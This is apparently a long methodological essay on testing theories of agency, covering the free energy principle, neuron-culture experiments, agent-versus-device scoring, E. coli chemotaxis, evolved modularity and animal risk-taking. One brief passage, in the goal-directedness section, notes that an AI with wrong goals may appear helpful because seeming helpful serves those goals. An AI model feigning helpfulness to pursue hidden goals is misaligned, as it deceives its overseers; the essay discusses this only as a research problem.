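The fixed priors bring back the freedom that made Shah's construction possible, because a modeller who chooses them after watching an animal can fit any behaviour. If the animal keeps still, the modeller can give it a fixed prediction of stillness, and if it seeks danger, a fixed prediction of danger.

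Researchers have applied the principle to perception, movement, hallucinations in schizophrenia, the effects of psychedelic drugs and the design of brain-like computer chips. Kulveit has used it to compare large language models with brains. Friston and others want to extend it to all living things and ground it in physics. Kulveit likes the idea of a physics of agency, but is unsure whether this goes too far. He considers it fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists that brains predict their sensory inputs, but more controversial that the same machinery guides action.

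Friston accepts that nobody can falsify the free energy principle, and compares it to the principle of least action in mechanics. Physicists combine least action with a formula for a particular system, such as a pendulum or a magnetic field, derive how that system should move or change, and test that prediction rather than least action itself. In the same way, a neuroscientist has to add a specific model of some neurons to the free energy principle to get a testable prediction.

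This defence is reasonable, but it means that when a specific model succeeds, most of the credit belongs to that model rather than to the principle. Least action earned its standing because the same few short formulas gave precise predictions for an enormous range of phenomena. The free energy principle won't earn trust in the same way if modellers have to fit a new generative model to each type of cell after the fact.

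### Neurons in a dish

The most careful attempt to test the free-energy principle uses brain cells in a dish. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015) called its results "entirely consistent" with the principle. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, again asked whether the cells' responses were consistent with it. Such consistency is weak evidence for a theory that can fit any result. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, grant that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, so they set out to predict data in advance.

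The researchers grew neurons from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes. A computer generated two hidden signals, each randomly on or off every second, and 32 of the electrodes delivered pulses that mixed them, much as every microphone at a party picks up two people talking at once. Sixteen of these electrodes copied the first signal with a probability of 75 per cent and otherwise copied the second. The other 16 did the reverse. Each session had 256 seconds of pulses followed by 244 seconds of rest, and 100 sessions took about 14 hours. Over these sessions, some groups of neurons came to respond mainly to the first signal and others mainly to the second, although nothing marked which signal each pulse came from.

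To predict this learning, Isomura and colleagues modelled the neurons as a simple network with two units, one for each signal. They worked backwards from the equation for the network's activity to a cost function, which the activity drives down. Earlier work had shown that this cost function has the same form as variational free energy. Because the forms match, the units' activity can be read as a belief about which signals are on, the connection strengths as beliefs about how the signals are mixed, and the firing thresholds as the prior probability that a signal is on.

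They estimated the thresholds and the starting connections from the first ten sessions, and used the equations to predict the other ninety without further recordings. Across 30 experiments, the squared error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4 per cent up to the last session. The model also predicted more than 80 per cent of the responses in the last session.

In another test, they added either bicuculline, which made the neurons more excitable, or diazepam, which made them less excitable. They interpret this as changing the network's prior. Simulated networks with a prior of 0.8 or 0.2, instead of the correct 0.5, learned to separate the signals much less well, and so did the drugged neurons.

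A 2025 review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls this the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform this kind of inference. The predictions could have failed, but it is less clear how much they support the free energy principle, because the cost function and the free energy are the same function under two names. The learning rule strengthens connections when input and response coincide, and a second term keeps them in bounds. A neuroscientist who did not know the free energy principle could write down the same network and learning rule, and would then make identical predictions.

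Isomura and colleagues answer that the principle requires activity and learning to reduce the same function, whereas a made-up learning rule need not. They add that cruder rules, which just strengthen connections between neurons that are active together, can't solve even simple versions of the separation problem. But in their main text they don't compare such a rule with the recordings, or report how well one would predict the recordings by assuming that the connections stopped changing after session ten.

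That comparison matters because a forecast could miss most of the learning and still have a small error. To measure the error, they convert every strength to a number between 0 and 1, then divide the squared difference between the predicted and estimated strengths by the squared size of the estimates. If the estimate is 0.6 and the prediction is 0.5, the error is 0.01/0.36, or less than 3 per cent.

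The data also have two problems. Of the 30 main experiments, 23 came from recordings made for the 2015 study, so the researchers already knew that these neurons learned to separate the signals. They also sorted the electrodes into groups by average preference over all 100 sessions, including the 90 they meant to predict. This sorting makes each group more likely to show the expected preference by the end, though it can't produce a learning curve by itself.

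### Do living things meet the principle's conditions?

Two papers from 2022 question an earlier step, the claim that the mathematics applies to living things at all. Friston's general derivation requires a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings. An observer who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. The usual example of a blanket is a cell's membrane.

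In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Friston's school uses "Markov blanket" for two different things. In statistics, it is a way to decide which variables in a model one can ignore. In much of the free energy literature, it is a real boundary between an organism and the world. They argue that the statistical mathematics does not establish that this boundary exists without further assumptions. Maxwell Ramstead, who has worked with Friston, questioned the distinction in a reply, partly on the grounds that scientific models are tools and need not depict reality. That view supports using the free energy principle as a tool, but it makes it harder to claim that the principle has revealed where organisms begin and end.

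In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Miguel Aguilera and colleagues checked the derivation on some of the simplest possible systems, with linear equations and random noise. They found that the required conditions held only for a narrow range of settings that excluded the usual asymmetry between sensing and acting. They also found that the derivation treats the average of a system's motion as the motion of its average state, though in general the two differ. Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa replied by working out when a system with few connections between inside and outside has a Markov blanket, and agreed that it doesn't always have one. Friston and colleagues have since restated the theory in terms of whole paths through time.

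The neuron experiment used a different derivation of free energy, based on the network's cost function, so these criticisms don't affect its numerical results. But good predictions for neurons in a dish don't answer the criticisms.

### Scoring an agent model against a rival

One way to test a flexible theory is to compare it with a rival explanation. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* notes that expected utility theory predicts little unless it is combined with some measure of complexity, so that simple goals count for more than contrived ones. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people can explain the same object mechanically or as if it had beliefs and desires, and that the better choice depends on the object. Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than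 a wish to reach the ground does. For a program that plays Go, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its internal numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

They tested the idea on an object moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device model treats the object as reacting to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ possible sets of reactions to them. The agent model assumes that the object wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it. Each model's probability is spread over all its versions in advance, so that it isn't judged only on the version that turns out to fit best. The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability each model gave to the moves that actually happened, so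 lower is better.

| Movement | Device model | Agent model |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning at every wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of one point means that one model made the movement about 2.7 times as probable as the other did. The agent model made the straight path more than 900 times as probable as the device model did, while the device model made the circles well over 100 million times as probable as the agent model did. Even the clumsy 66-step route counts as agent-like, because so few random routes would have reached that balloon.

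By the same scoring, the claim that a system maximises *something* has no predictive value, although it is true. Shah's construction amounts to an agent model with a separate utility function for every possible sequence of moves. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4²⁵ sequences of 25 steps. If each utility function gets equal weight, each sequence gets a probability of 1/4²⁵, which gives a score of 34.7, the same as pure guessing.

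It is also useful to compare both models with guessing. On the random movement, guessing would score 138.6, better than either model. Orseau and colleagues still calculate a 92 per cent probability that the object is a device, because their calculation allows only two explanations. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids this problem by comparing how well a goal predicts behaviour with chance.

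The result also depends on which agent model is compared with the device model. In one trial, the object headed for a balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to another. An agent model with one fixed goal scored 92.1, clearly worse than the device model's 64.5. An agent model that allowed occasional changes of goal scored 30.3, better than the device model. Allowing such changes is sensible because people do change their minds, but a theorist who adds them only after a bad score has another way to make the theory fit any result.

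*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes from problems of this kind that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. It argues that such scores show only how well a formal model fits a system, and that the same is true of attempts to detect goals inside a neural network. This is probably right, but a test only needs to compare how well the models fit. If everyone agrees on the competing models beforehand, they can determine objectively which one predicts better.

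A more serious problem is that two models of an agent can assign it different goals and still predict the same behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an AI with the wrong goals may still look helpful because looking helpful serves those goals. No score based on that behaviour can distinguish the good goal from the bad one. Researchers need a situation in which the two goals lead to different actions, or evidence from inside the system.

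### When a theory spreads faster than its evidence

A theory's popularity in many fields is poor evidence that it has passed tests there. In 1956 Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory eight years earlier, published a one-page editorial called *The Bandwagon*. Researchers in biology, psychology, linguistics and economics had taken up his theory, and he thought people had inflated its importance beyond what it had achieved. He warned that moving words like "information" and "entropy" into a new field was not enough. If people in some situation behave like an ideal decoder, he wrote, this is "an experimental and not a mathematical fact". Whether a bacterium behaves like an ideal gambler is also a question for experiment.

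Catastrophe theory became fashionable in the 1970s. The French mathematician René Thom had proved that when a system settles into the lowest point of a smooth landscape, and at most four factors slowly change that landscape, its sudden jumps typically take one of seven standard forms. Christopher Zeeman, a British mathematician, used these forms to model dogs torn between fear and rage, stock market crashes and prison riots. In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked such applications in *Nature*. A sudden jump does not show that the theorem's conditions hold, and quantities like "rage" had no natural scale, so the modeller had great freedom in drawing the curve. Thom defended catastrophe theory as a language or method, not a theory that experiments could refute. Friston says much the same of his free energy principle.

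Catastrophe theory did better in optics. It describes the bright curves that sunlight makes on the bottom of a swimming pool, and Michael Berry and other physicists used it to work out the fine patterns of light around such curves, which experimenters could measure. The physicists already knew the equations for light, so they could check that the theorem's conditions held, whereas nobody had such equations for the behavior of dogs or prisoners.

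### A procedure

A researcher should fix the theory's definitions before running the experiment. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) cites the distinction Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings drew in 1995 between a weak and a strong notion of agency. The weak notion requires only autonomy, interaction with others, timely reactions and some initiative. The strong one adds properties such as belief, intention and obligation. A bacterium might meet the weak notion but hardly the strong one, so if the researcher can switch between them after the experiment, no result with bacteria can count against the theory. The researcher should also specify in advance what the utility function covers and what the fixed priors are.

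The theory then needs a rival that makes a different prediction. For the neurons in the dish, one rival is that the connections stop changing after session ten, and another is a simpler learning rule. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) gives a more general method of asking how other disciplines would model the same system. A slime mould, a single-celled organism, can find the shortest path through a maze to food. A control engineer can model it as a set of feedback loops and predict that it won't do better in later trials. A developmental biologist might expect it to adapt to new disturbances in ways that simple feedback can't explain. An experimenter can run the maze again, or disturb the organism in an unfamiliar way, and see which model predicts better.

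Before collecting data, the researcher should write down a numerical result that the theory rules out. In a repeat of the neuron experiment, for example, the researcher could count the theory as having failed unless its error is at least a quarter smaller than the best rival's. The researcher should also list the conditions the test relies on, such as healthy neurons and working electrodes, and say how to check them. Otherwise, the researcher could too easily blame the equipment for an unwelcome result.

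Data that helped to build a theory cannot also test it. Old data can still test it if the theorist did not use them to build it. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein explained the difference in 1915, this still counted as strong evidence for his theory, because the theory had no adjustable number that he could have fitted to Mercury. In the neuron experiment, a cleaner test would use new cultures throughout and sort the electrodes without looking at the sessions that the theory has to predict. Wentworth's work on subagents started from the failure of coherence theorems in financial markets, so the fact that it fits those markets is no evidence for it. To gain support from markets, it would have to predict something about them that he did not have in mind when he developed it.

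If the theory does well, the researcher still has to say what kind of success it was. Only a confirmed prediction, meaning a result that the theory made likely and its rivals did not, should raise confidence that the theory is true. A working tool helps people measure, design or control something, whether or not the theory behind it is true. If doctors could use the free energy equations to estimate a patient's priors and choose a better treatment, the equations would be useful, but mainly for patients like those the doctors had tried them on. A redescription puts known facts into new terms, which can also be valuable. William Rowan Hamilton's reformulation of Newton's mechanics made no new predictions about the planets, but physicists later used it to develop quantum mechanics.

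The neuron experiment confirmed a prediction of the two-unit network, though a weaker one than the 4 per cent figure suggests. The same experiment is not yet as good a test of the free energy principle. Until someone shows that learning rules that violate the principle predict the recordings less well, the principle is closer to a redescription of the recordings than a prediction of them.

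## How to test a theory of agency in biology

Researchers can take a simple organism apart and check a theory against its mechanism as well as its behaviour. The best-understood example is chemotaxis, the movement of cells towards or away from chemicals, in the gut bacterium E. coli. Wentworth's interest in agency partly began with this example. In an interview with AXRP, he pointed out that biologists describe E. coli as collecting information, keeping a model of the world and making decisions, while their mathematical models are equations for chemical reactions. Nobody has a general method for deriving goals and beliefs from the equations.

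### How E. coli finds food

E. coli swims with several thin filaments, each turned by a rotary motor. When the motors all turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a run, for about a second. When some of them turn clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles on the spot until it points in a roughly random direction. The cell is too small to compare the concentration of food at its two ends reliably, so it compares the current concentration with that of the last few seconds. If the concentration has been rising, the run tends to last longer. Runs towards food are therefore longer on average than runs away from it, and the cell drifts towards the food without choosing a direction.

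When receptors on the cell's surface bind an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, an enzyme attached to the receptors, CheA, becomes less active. CheA adds phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY, which then makes the motors turn clockwise and the cell tumble. The cell therefore tumbles less often when more attractant binds to its receptors.

A slower process then reverses the change. One enzyme, CheR, attaches chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors, and another, CheB, removes them. The tags make CheA more active. After a rise in attractant, the tags build up over about ten seconds until CheA is as active as before, even though the attractant is still there. Biologists call this adaptation. Without it, CheA would be almost inactive in a rich broth, and the bacterium could hardly detect a further rise in attractant.

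### A theorem about adaptation

CheA's activity returns to its old level very precisely, and biologists had two kinds of explanation for this. Evolution might have tuned the amounts of the various proteins so that their effects cancel, or the arrangement of the reactions might guarantee the result whatever the amounts, as in a model that Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler published in 1997. To test this, Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) changed the levels of the chemotaxis proteins in living cells. If the network were finely tuned, these changes should have made adaptation less precise. The cells' steady behaviour and the time they took to adapt varied a great deal, but the precision of adaptation did not.

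Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, explained the result with control theory, the mathematics of devices such as thermostats and autopilots. In a simplified version of the Barkai–Leibler model, CheR adds tags at a constant rate *r*, while CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate *b* times the activity *a*. The number of tags *m* then changes at the rate

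d*m*/d*t* = *r* − *ba*.

The number of tags can only stop changing when *a* equals *r*/*b*. The concentration of attractant does not appear in this condition, so the activity has to return to the same value in any constant concentration. If *a*₀ stands for *r*/*b*, the number of tags at time *t* is

*m*(*t*) = *m*(0) + *b* ∫ (*a*₀ − *a*) d*t*,

with the integral running from 0 to *t*. The tags keep a running total of how far the activity has been from its resting value, and for how long. Engineers call this integral feedback. The equation also accounts for what Alon and colleagues saw. Extra CheR raises *r*, which changes the resting activity, but the cell still returns exactly to the new resting activity after a disturbance.

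Simpler kinds of feedback can't bring the error to zero. Suppose attractant lowers the activity by one unit, and the cell corrects by nine times whatever error remains. The error settles at 0.1, because the correction is then 0.9 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. It can't reach zero, because the correction would then be zero too. A correction based on a running total of the error can continue after the error is gone. John Doyle, one of Yi's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine (2019) that the proof is an old theorem in control theory.

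Yi and colleagues argue that robust perfect adaptation requires integral control in some form. This is close to a selection theorem, because they infer an internal structure from a property that selection could favour. The experiment tested the Barkai–Leibler model, which passed, but it did not test the theorem. If precision had fallen with protein levels, biologists would have concluded that E. coli does not adapt robustly, and the theorem would not have applied to it.

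The theorem allows other designs when its conditions don't hold. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that nearly perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* notes other known mechanisms, such as circuits in which a stimulus acts on the output directly and also triggers something that opposes that effect. The theorem's guarantee also covers only constant surroundings, whereas a swimming cell keeps changing its surroundings by moving. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) points out that exact adaptation alone does not settle how other features, such as the speed of adaptation, affect the cell's success in finding food.

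### A speed limit measured in bits

A second line of work asks how well E. coli uses what it senses. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, derived an upper limit on the speed at which a cell can climb a gradient, given how much information it gets about the gradient:

*v*/*v*₀ ≤ *F* √(ln 2 × *I* / 12*D*).

Here *v* is the average speed up the gradient, *v*₀ is the swimming speed, and *I* is the information the cell gets about how the concentration is changing, in bits per second. *D* measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course. *F* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the cell runs and tumbles, and is about 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, a cell needs four times the information to double its maximum average speed up the gradient.

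A cell would need about one bit per run to know whether it was swimming up or down the gradient, but the formula implies that a hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb at about 6 per cent of swimming speed. A hundredth of a bit is what someone gets from a tip about a coin toss that is right 56 per cent of the time. A cell can still move up the gradient by making thousands of decisions that are only slightly better than random.

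To find out how close real cells come to the limit, Mattingly and colleagues stuck bacteria to glass, raised and lowered the attractant by 10 per cent ten times each, and recorded CheA's response with fluorescent proteins. They also recorded how much CheA's activity fluctuated when the attractant was constant. From these measurements and the tracks of swimming cells, they calculated the information rate. They then measured how fast free-swimming cells climbed gradients of known steepness. In a gradient where the concentration grows 2.7-fold over five millimetres, a cell gets about one bit every two minutes. That limits its climbing speed to about 6 per cent of its swimming speed, and the cells climbed at about 4 per cent. Across the gradients tested, cells reached 66 ± 5 per cent of the limit.

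The model could have failed this comparison, because the limit was calculated without using the climbing speeds. Cells that climbed faster than the limit would have shown that the model was wrong somewhere. But the theory did not predict 66 per cent, and 10 per cent would have fit the formula just as well. The comparison was really a test of the claim that selection has made E. coli efficient at using information, and nobody had said beforehand what figure would count against that claim.

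In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria sense chemicals about as well as physics allows. Molecules reach a receptor at random, so even a perfect counter of molecules would be unsure of the concentration. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues tested the claim in their next study, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024). They calculated how much a perfect counter could learn, and found that a typical cell captures only about 1 per cent of that information in shallow gradients and up to 10 per cent in steeper ones. Although E. coli makes good use of the information it has, it misses most of what is available, mainly because of noise inside the cell.

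How near an organism is to the optimum also depends on how the researcher defines the optimum. An earlier study put a marine bacterium within a factor of six of the physical limit, but it assumed that the cell judges each tenth of a second separately. Mattingly and colleagues point out that this bacterium's signal stays similar for about 0.45 seconds, so an ideal cell would average over that time. Uncertainty falls with the cube of the averaging time, so the correction puts the bacterium about 90 times further from the limit.

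After this result, Mattingly and colleagues gave up the idea that physics sets the limit and looked for limits inside the cell. The same receptors may have to work across a huge range of concentrations. Better sensing might use more energy than it is worth, or selection might favour some other task. With so many explanations available, a theory of optimal sensing could be made to fit any measurement, but the paper suggests a way to narrow them down. If some individual cells or mutants get much closer to the physical limit, the cell's machinery can't be what holds the others back, and the explanation must be energy use or a competing task.

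Robert Endres, a biophysicist at Imperial College London, doubts that the 1 per cent figure means poor performance. In a commentary, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), he notes that a simulated cell that used all the available information climbed only a few times faster. He then argues in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) that noise makes some runs too long and others too short, and that these errors average out in shallow gradients. Larger cells such as slime moulds choose a direction from differences across their bodies, so noise sends them the wrong way. Experiments show their performance falling as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise.

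This seems to conflict with the claim that information limits E. coli, but both could be right. Random errors may cancel, as Endres says, for a cell with a fixed sensitivity. But a cleaner signal could let a cell be more sensitive, and so climb faster than any noisy cell.

### What are the bacterium's goal and world model?

The work on adaptation partly answers Wentworth's question about the bacterium's world model. In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved, for linear systems, that a controller that robustly cancels a type of disturbance must contain a part that can reproduce the same type. For a constant disturbance, a part that can hold a constant value is enough. In E. coli, the chemical tags play this role. Their number rises and falls with the background concentration, so it records the recent concentration, and the cell in effect compares new molecules with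 that record.

If this is a world model, it consists of little more than one number. It contains no map, and as Endres stresses, the cell does not estimate the direction of the gradient. It helps the cell predict its surroundings in a minimal sense, since a longer run is useful only if a rising concentration tends to keep rising. Andrews, Yi and Iglesias (2006), in *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, add that the rates of tagging and untagging set the time over which the cell smooths out noise. A theory of world models would pass a real test if it could be used to identify the tags from the chemical equations alone. So far, biologists have found them by studying the chemistry first.

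Neither line of work derives the cell's goal. Mattingly and colleagues state that the goal of chemotaxis is to climb gradients, then measure how well cells do it. In a later paper, they allow that selection may also have favoured staying near places where food is concentrated. Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola have proposed that the cell's strategy maximises its worst-case intake of attractant across all possible surroundings.

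Das and ten Wolde (2026), in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, show how much depends on this choice. They measure information flowing from the surroundings into the cell's sensors, *T*₁, and information flowing from the sensors through the cell's movement back to what it senses next, *T*₂. For a simple model cell in a shallow gradient, where success means staying near a peak, performance in suitable units is

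*T*₁ / ½(*u* + 1/*u*), where *u* = √((2*T*₂ + 1)² − 1).

More incoming information always helps, but more of the second flow helps only until *u* reaches 1, when *T*₂ is about 0.2. Beyond that point the cell reacts so strongly that performance falls, so a cell with a lot of information flowing in both directions can be bad at its task. For a different model, the modellers measured success by climbing speed, and a detailed simulation of E. coli fitted the resulting relation without adjusting any parameters. The relation has not yet been tested on living cells. In each case the modellers chose the task, partly because it made the mathematics tractable.

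To find the goal, a researcher could work out how CheA should respond over time if the cell were built to climb quickly, to stay near peaks, or to do well even in the worst case, and then see which prediction best matches the measured response. This would be a fair comparison of the kind described earlier if each goal came with the same number of adjustable constants. The best match would still depend on where the bacteria evolved. Mattingly and colleagues note that researchers bred laboratory strains by selecting groups that migrated together through steep gradients, where a poor sensor is good enough.

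### Why evolved systems have separate parts

Modularity is the feature that Wentworth most often wants a selection theorem to explain. As a student he argued that organisms did not evolve to be understandable, but he recalls in the 2023 version of *The Plan* that a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon changed his mind. Mutations can fairly easily connect any two of the proteins that switch genes on and off, yet the networks these proteins form in real cells do not look random.

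It is not obvious why selection would produce separate parts, because a tangled design that shares components is often cheaper. Nadav Kashtan and Alon studied the question in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They simulated the evolution of small logic circuits with four inputs, *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*. One goal was

(*x* XOR *y*) AND (*z* XOR *w*),

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is on. When they kept this goal fixed, evolution found working circuits, but they were usually tangled. Kashtan and Alon then switched every 20 generations between this goal and a second one that replaced AND with OR. The circuits now developed one part for each XOR and a third part that combined the results, so a few mutations to the third part were enough to meet the new goal.

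In the fixed-goal runs, the circuits were not modular even though the task was just as separable. This counts against the simple idea that systems become modular because their tasks have separable parts. Switching between goals that shared no subproblems did not produce modularity either, and modular circuits lost that structure once the goal stopped changing.

Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson offered a different explanation in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013). They doubted that natural surroundings change often enough in the required way. But an animal always has to grow its nerve connections, supply them with energy and wait for signals to travel along them. They evolved neural networks to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of a tiny artificial retina. Even when the goal stayed the same, networks selected for both accuracy and few connections became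 much more modular than networks selected only for accuracy, and adapted faster to new tasks.

Each study shows that a certain pressure can produce modularity in a simulation, but finding out whether it did so in nature requires data from organisms. In 2007 Merav Parter, Kashtan and Alon reported that bacteria from more variable habitats have more modular metabolic networks, as the changing-goals theory predicts. Kazuhiro Takemoto repeated the analysis in 2013 with more complete data on metabolic reactions and could not confirm the link. He concluded that the earlier pattern had probably come from gaps in the data. The theory still explains how modularity can arise, but it has lost its main evidence from real cells.

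A measurement problem affects all this work. Researchers usually divide a network into groups and calculate

*Q* = (share of connections inside groups) − (share expected by chance).

If a network has ten connections, four inside each of two groups and two between them, then eight tenths of the connections lie inside groups, compared with half by chance, so *Q* is 0.3. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth called such measures hacky. He wants to measure the information that passes between parts, because two parts can be joined by a single connection and still depend on each other completely. With the wrong measure, he expects theorems to need strong assumptions and have weak conclusions.

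### Does modularity carry over to neural networks?

Clune and other colleagues had already reported in 2010 that HyperNEAT did not produce modular networks on the retina task. HyperNEAT evolves neural networks through a compact set of growth rules, a little as genes guide the growth of a brain. Performance improved when the researchers imposed a modular structure by hand, so modularity would have been an advantage, but two techniques meant to encourage it had no detectable effect. In 2011 Phillip Verbancsics and Kenneth Stanley had more success after they let the growth rules separately determine which connections exist and started evolution with a preference for short ones. A selection theorem therefore has to cover which variations the search process can reach as well as which ones it rewards.

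Most AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's connection strengths at once in small steps. Daniel Filan and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained this way usually divide into groups of strongly connected neurons more cleanly than untrained networks do, and often more cleanly than networks with the same connection strengths shuffled. But such a group does not necessarily do a separate job. Róbert Csordás and colleagues searched for the connections a network relies on for a particular operation, and found that common types of network often don't reuse the same part when the same operation comes up in a different place.

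The connection-cost account has carried over best to neural networks. In 2023 Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark assigned each neuron in a network a position in space and penalized long connections during training. Small networks then developed visibly separate parts. This supports the idea that connection costs lead to modularity, but it provides little evidence about ordinary training, which doesn't penalize distance. The usual penalty on large connection strengths is a weak substitute, because it can favour many weak connections over a few strong ones.

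In 2022 a team that included Callum McDougall and Lucius Bushnaq, mentored by Wentworth, looked for selection theorems for modularity. They reviewed the biological theories and explored the idea that training favours modular networks because it favours solutions that still work after small changes. If a network has independent parts, one part can change without requiring changes to the rest. The project produced a list of ten experiments for others to run, but no general theorem.

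Bushnaq and other colleagues later developed a method that describes a network's activity in terms of features that interact as little as possible. In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), they reported that it worked better than a standard method on a network that does arithmetic and on one that classifies images. It brought no substantial improvement on language models, and they concluded that in its current form it was not suitable for large language models. The failure might mean that language models are less modular than the theory suggests, or that the method looks for modularity in the wrong way, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

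### The energy-budget rule

The theory of risk-taking in animals made a clearer prediction and did worse. Suppose a small bird needs 100 units of energy by nightfall to survive until morning. It can feed at a steady site or a variable one, and both give the same amount on average. If the bird's total follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its chance of survival is

Φ((*μ* − 100)/*σ*),

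where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Let *σ* be 5 at the steady site and 20 at the variable one. If the bird can expect 110 units, its risk of starving is about 2 per cent at the steady site and 31 per cent at the variable one. If it can expect only 90, its chance of surviving is about 2 per cent at the steady site and 31 per cent at the variable one. Hence the energy-budget rule, which the biologist David Stephens derived in 1981. An animal should avoid risk when it expects to meet its needs and seek risk when it does not.

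This looked like an exemplary success for a theory of agency. The theory started from a selection pressure, derived a utility function, and predicted a reversal that few people would otherwise have expected, and the first experiments supported it. Thomas Caraco and colleagues gave yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, a choice between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. The birds preferred the fixed number when they could expect to meet their energy needs, and the variable number when they could not. In a later experiment, lowering the temperature, which makes a bird burn more energy, made juncos switch from avoiding risk to seeking it.

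Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed three decades of such research in *Triumphs and trials of the risk paradigm* (2013) and found that experiments had mostly failed to support the energy-budget rule. Hungry animals did not reliably become risk-seeking. Their choices depended far more on whether it was the amount of food that varied or the delay before it arrived. Whatever the state of their reserves, animals tended to prefer variable delays and to avoid variable amounts or be indifferent to them, a pattern the rule doesn't predict.

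One alternative explanation, which doesn't involve hunger, is that animals, like people, remember large quantities less precisely than small ones, with an error roughly proportional to the size. Suppose a starling chooses between two sites by recalling one past meal from each and going where the recalled meal was larger. The first site always gives four seeds, and the second gives two or six. If the typical memory error is 30 per cent, the bird recalls a larger meal from the fixed site about 55 per cent of the time, because it sometimes remembers six seeds as fewer than four. When the sites differ in delay instead, the bird chooses the shorter recalled wait, so the same process favours the variable site. Preferences for variable delays are usually too strong for imprecise memory to explain alone, and many researchers add that animals are disproportionately attracted to food available almost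 at once.

A theorist could defend the rule by arguing that a laboratory bird may never be in real danger of starving, and that an animal that makes hundreds of small choices a day faces a different problem from one that makes a single choice. These defences are weak unless the theorist states them before the experiment.

The mathematics is still correct for any creature that faces a sharp threshold and has one decision to make, but biologists have had to revise the belief that animals' choices follow from it. The experiments counted against the claim that someone who knows what natural selection favors can work out what the resulting animal will prefer. An animal may instead rely on simple habits of memory and choice that served its ancestors well in most situations. The experiments did not show that animals have no utility function, but the claim that they have one is less useful, since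 Shah's construction guarantees that some function will fit whatever they do.

In 2016 Efrat Dener, Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh tested the idea on pea plants, which have no brain. They divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients. The level was constant in one pot and varied in the other. When nutrients were scarce on average, the plants grew more roots in the variable pot, and when nutrients were plentiful, they grew more in the constant one, as the theory predicts.

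## How to test a theory of agency in economics

Wentworth's theory of agency failed a test in economics when he concluded that the world's financial markets need not maximise any one thing. He revised his account of what an agent is, and four years later he took back part of the revision.

### Two towns with the same apples

Thousands of traders in a large financial market look for mispriced assets, so an outsider can rarely drain money from the market through a series of trades. The coherence theorems seem to imply that such a market acts like an expected utility maximiser. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains that this implication first interested Wentworth because a market's utility function, if it had one, would be central to understanding the market.

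Economists call this imagined maximiser a representative agent, a single consumer whose choices match the combined choices of everyone in the economy. Macroeconomists often build models around one. Kirman (1992) argues in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that this practice has no plausible justification, even if every real consumer is a perfect utility maximiser.

A small example shows the problem. A town has 100 apples, 100 sacks of grain and two traders. A trader with *a* apples and *g* sacks has utility *a*^(2/3) *g*^(1/3) if they are the first trader, and *a*^(1/3) *g*^(2/3) if they are the second. With these utilities, the first trader always puts two thirds of their wealth into apples and the second puts in one third. Let *w* be the first trader's share of the town's wealth, and *p* the price of an apple in sacks of grain. The town's total wealth is then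 100*p* + 100 sacks, and the apples alone are worth 100*p*. What the traders want to hold in apples has to equal what the apples are worth:

(⅔*w* + ⅓(1 − *w*)) × (100*p* + 100) = 100*p*,

which simplifies to

*p*/(1 + *p*) = (1 + *w*)/3.

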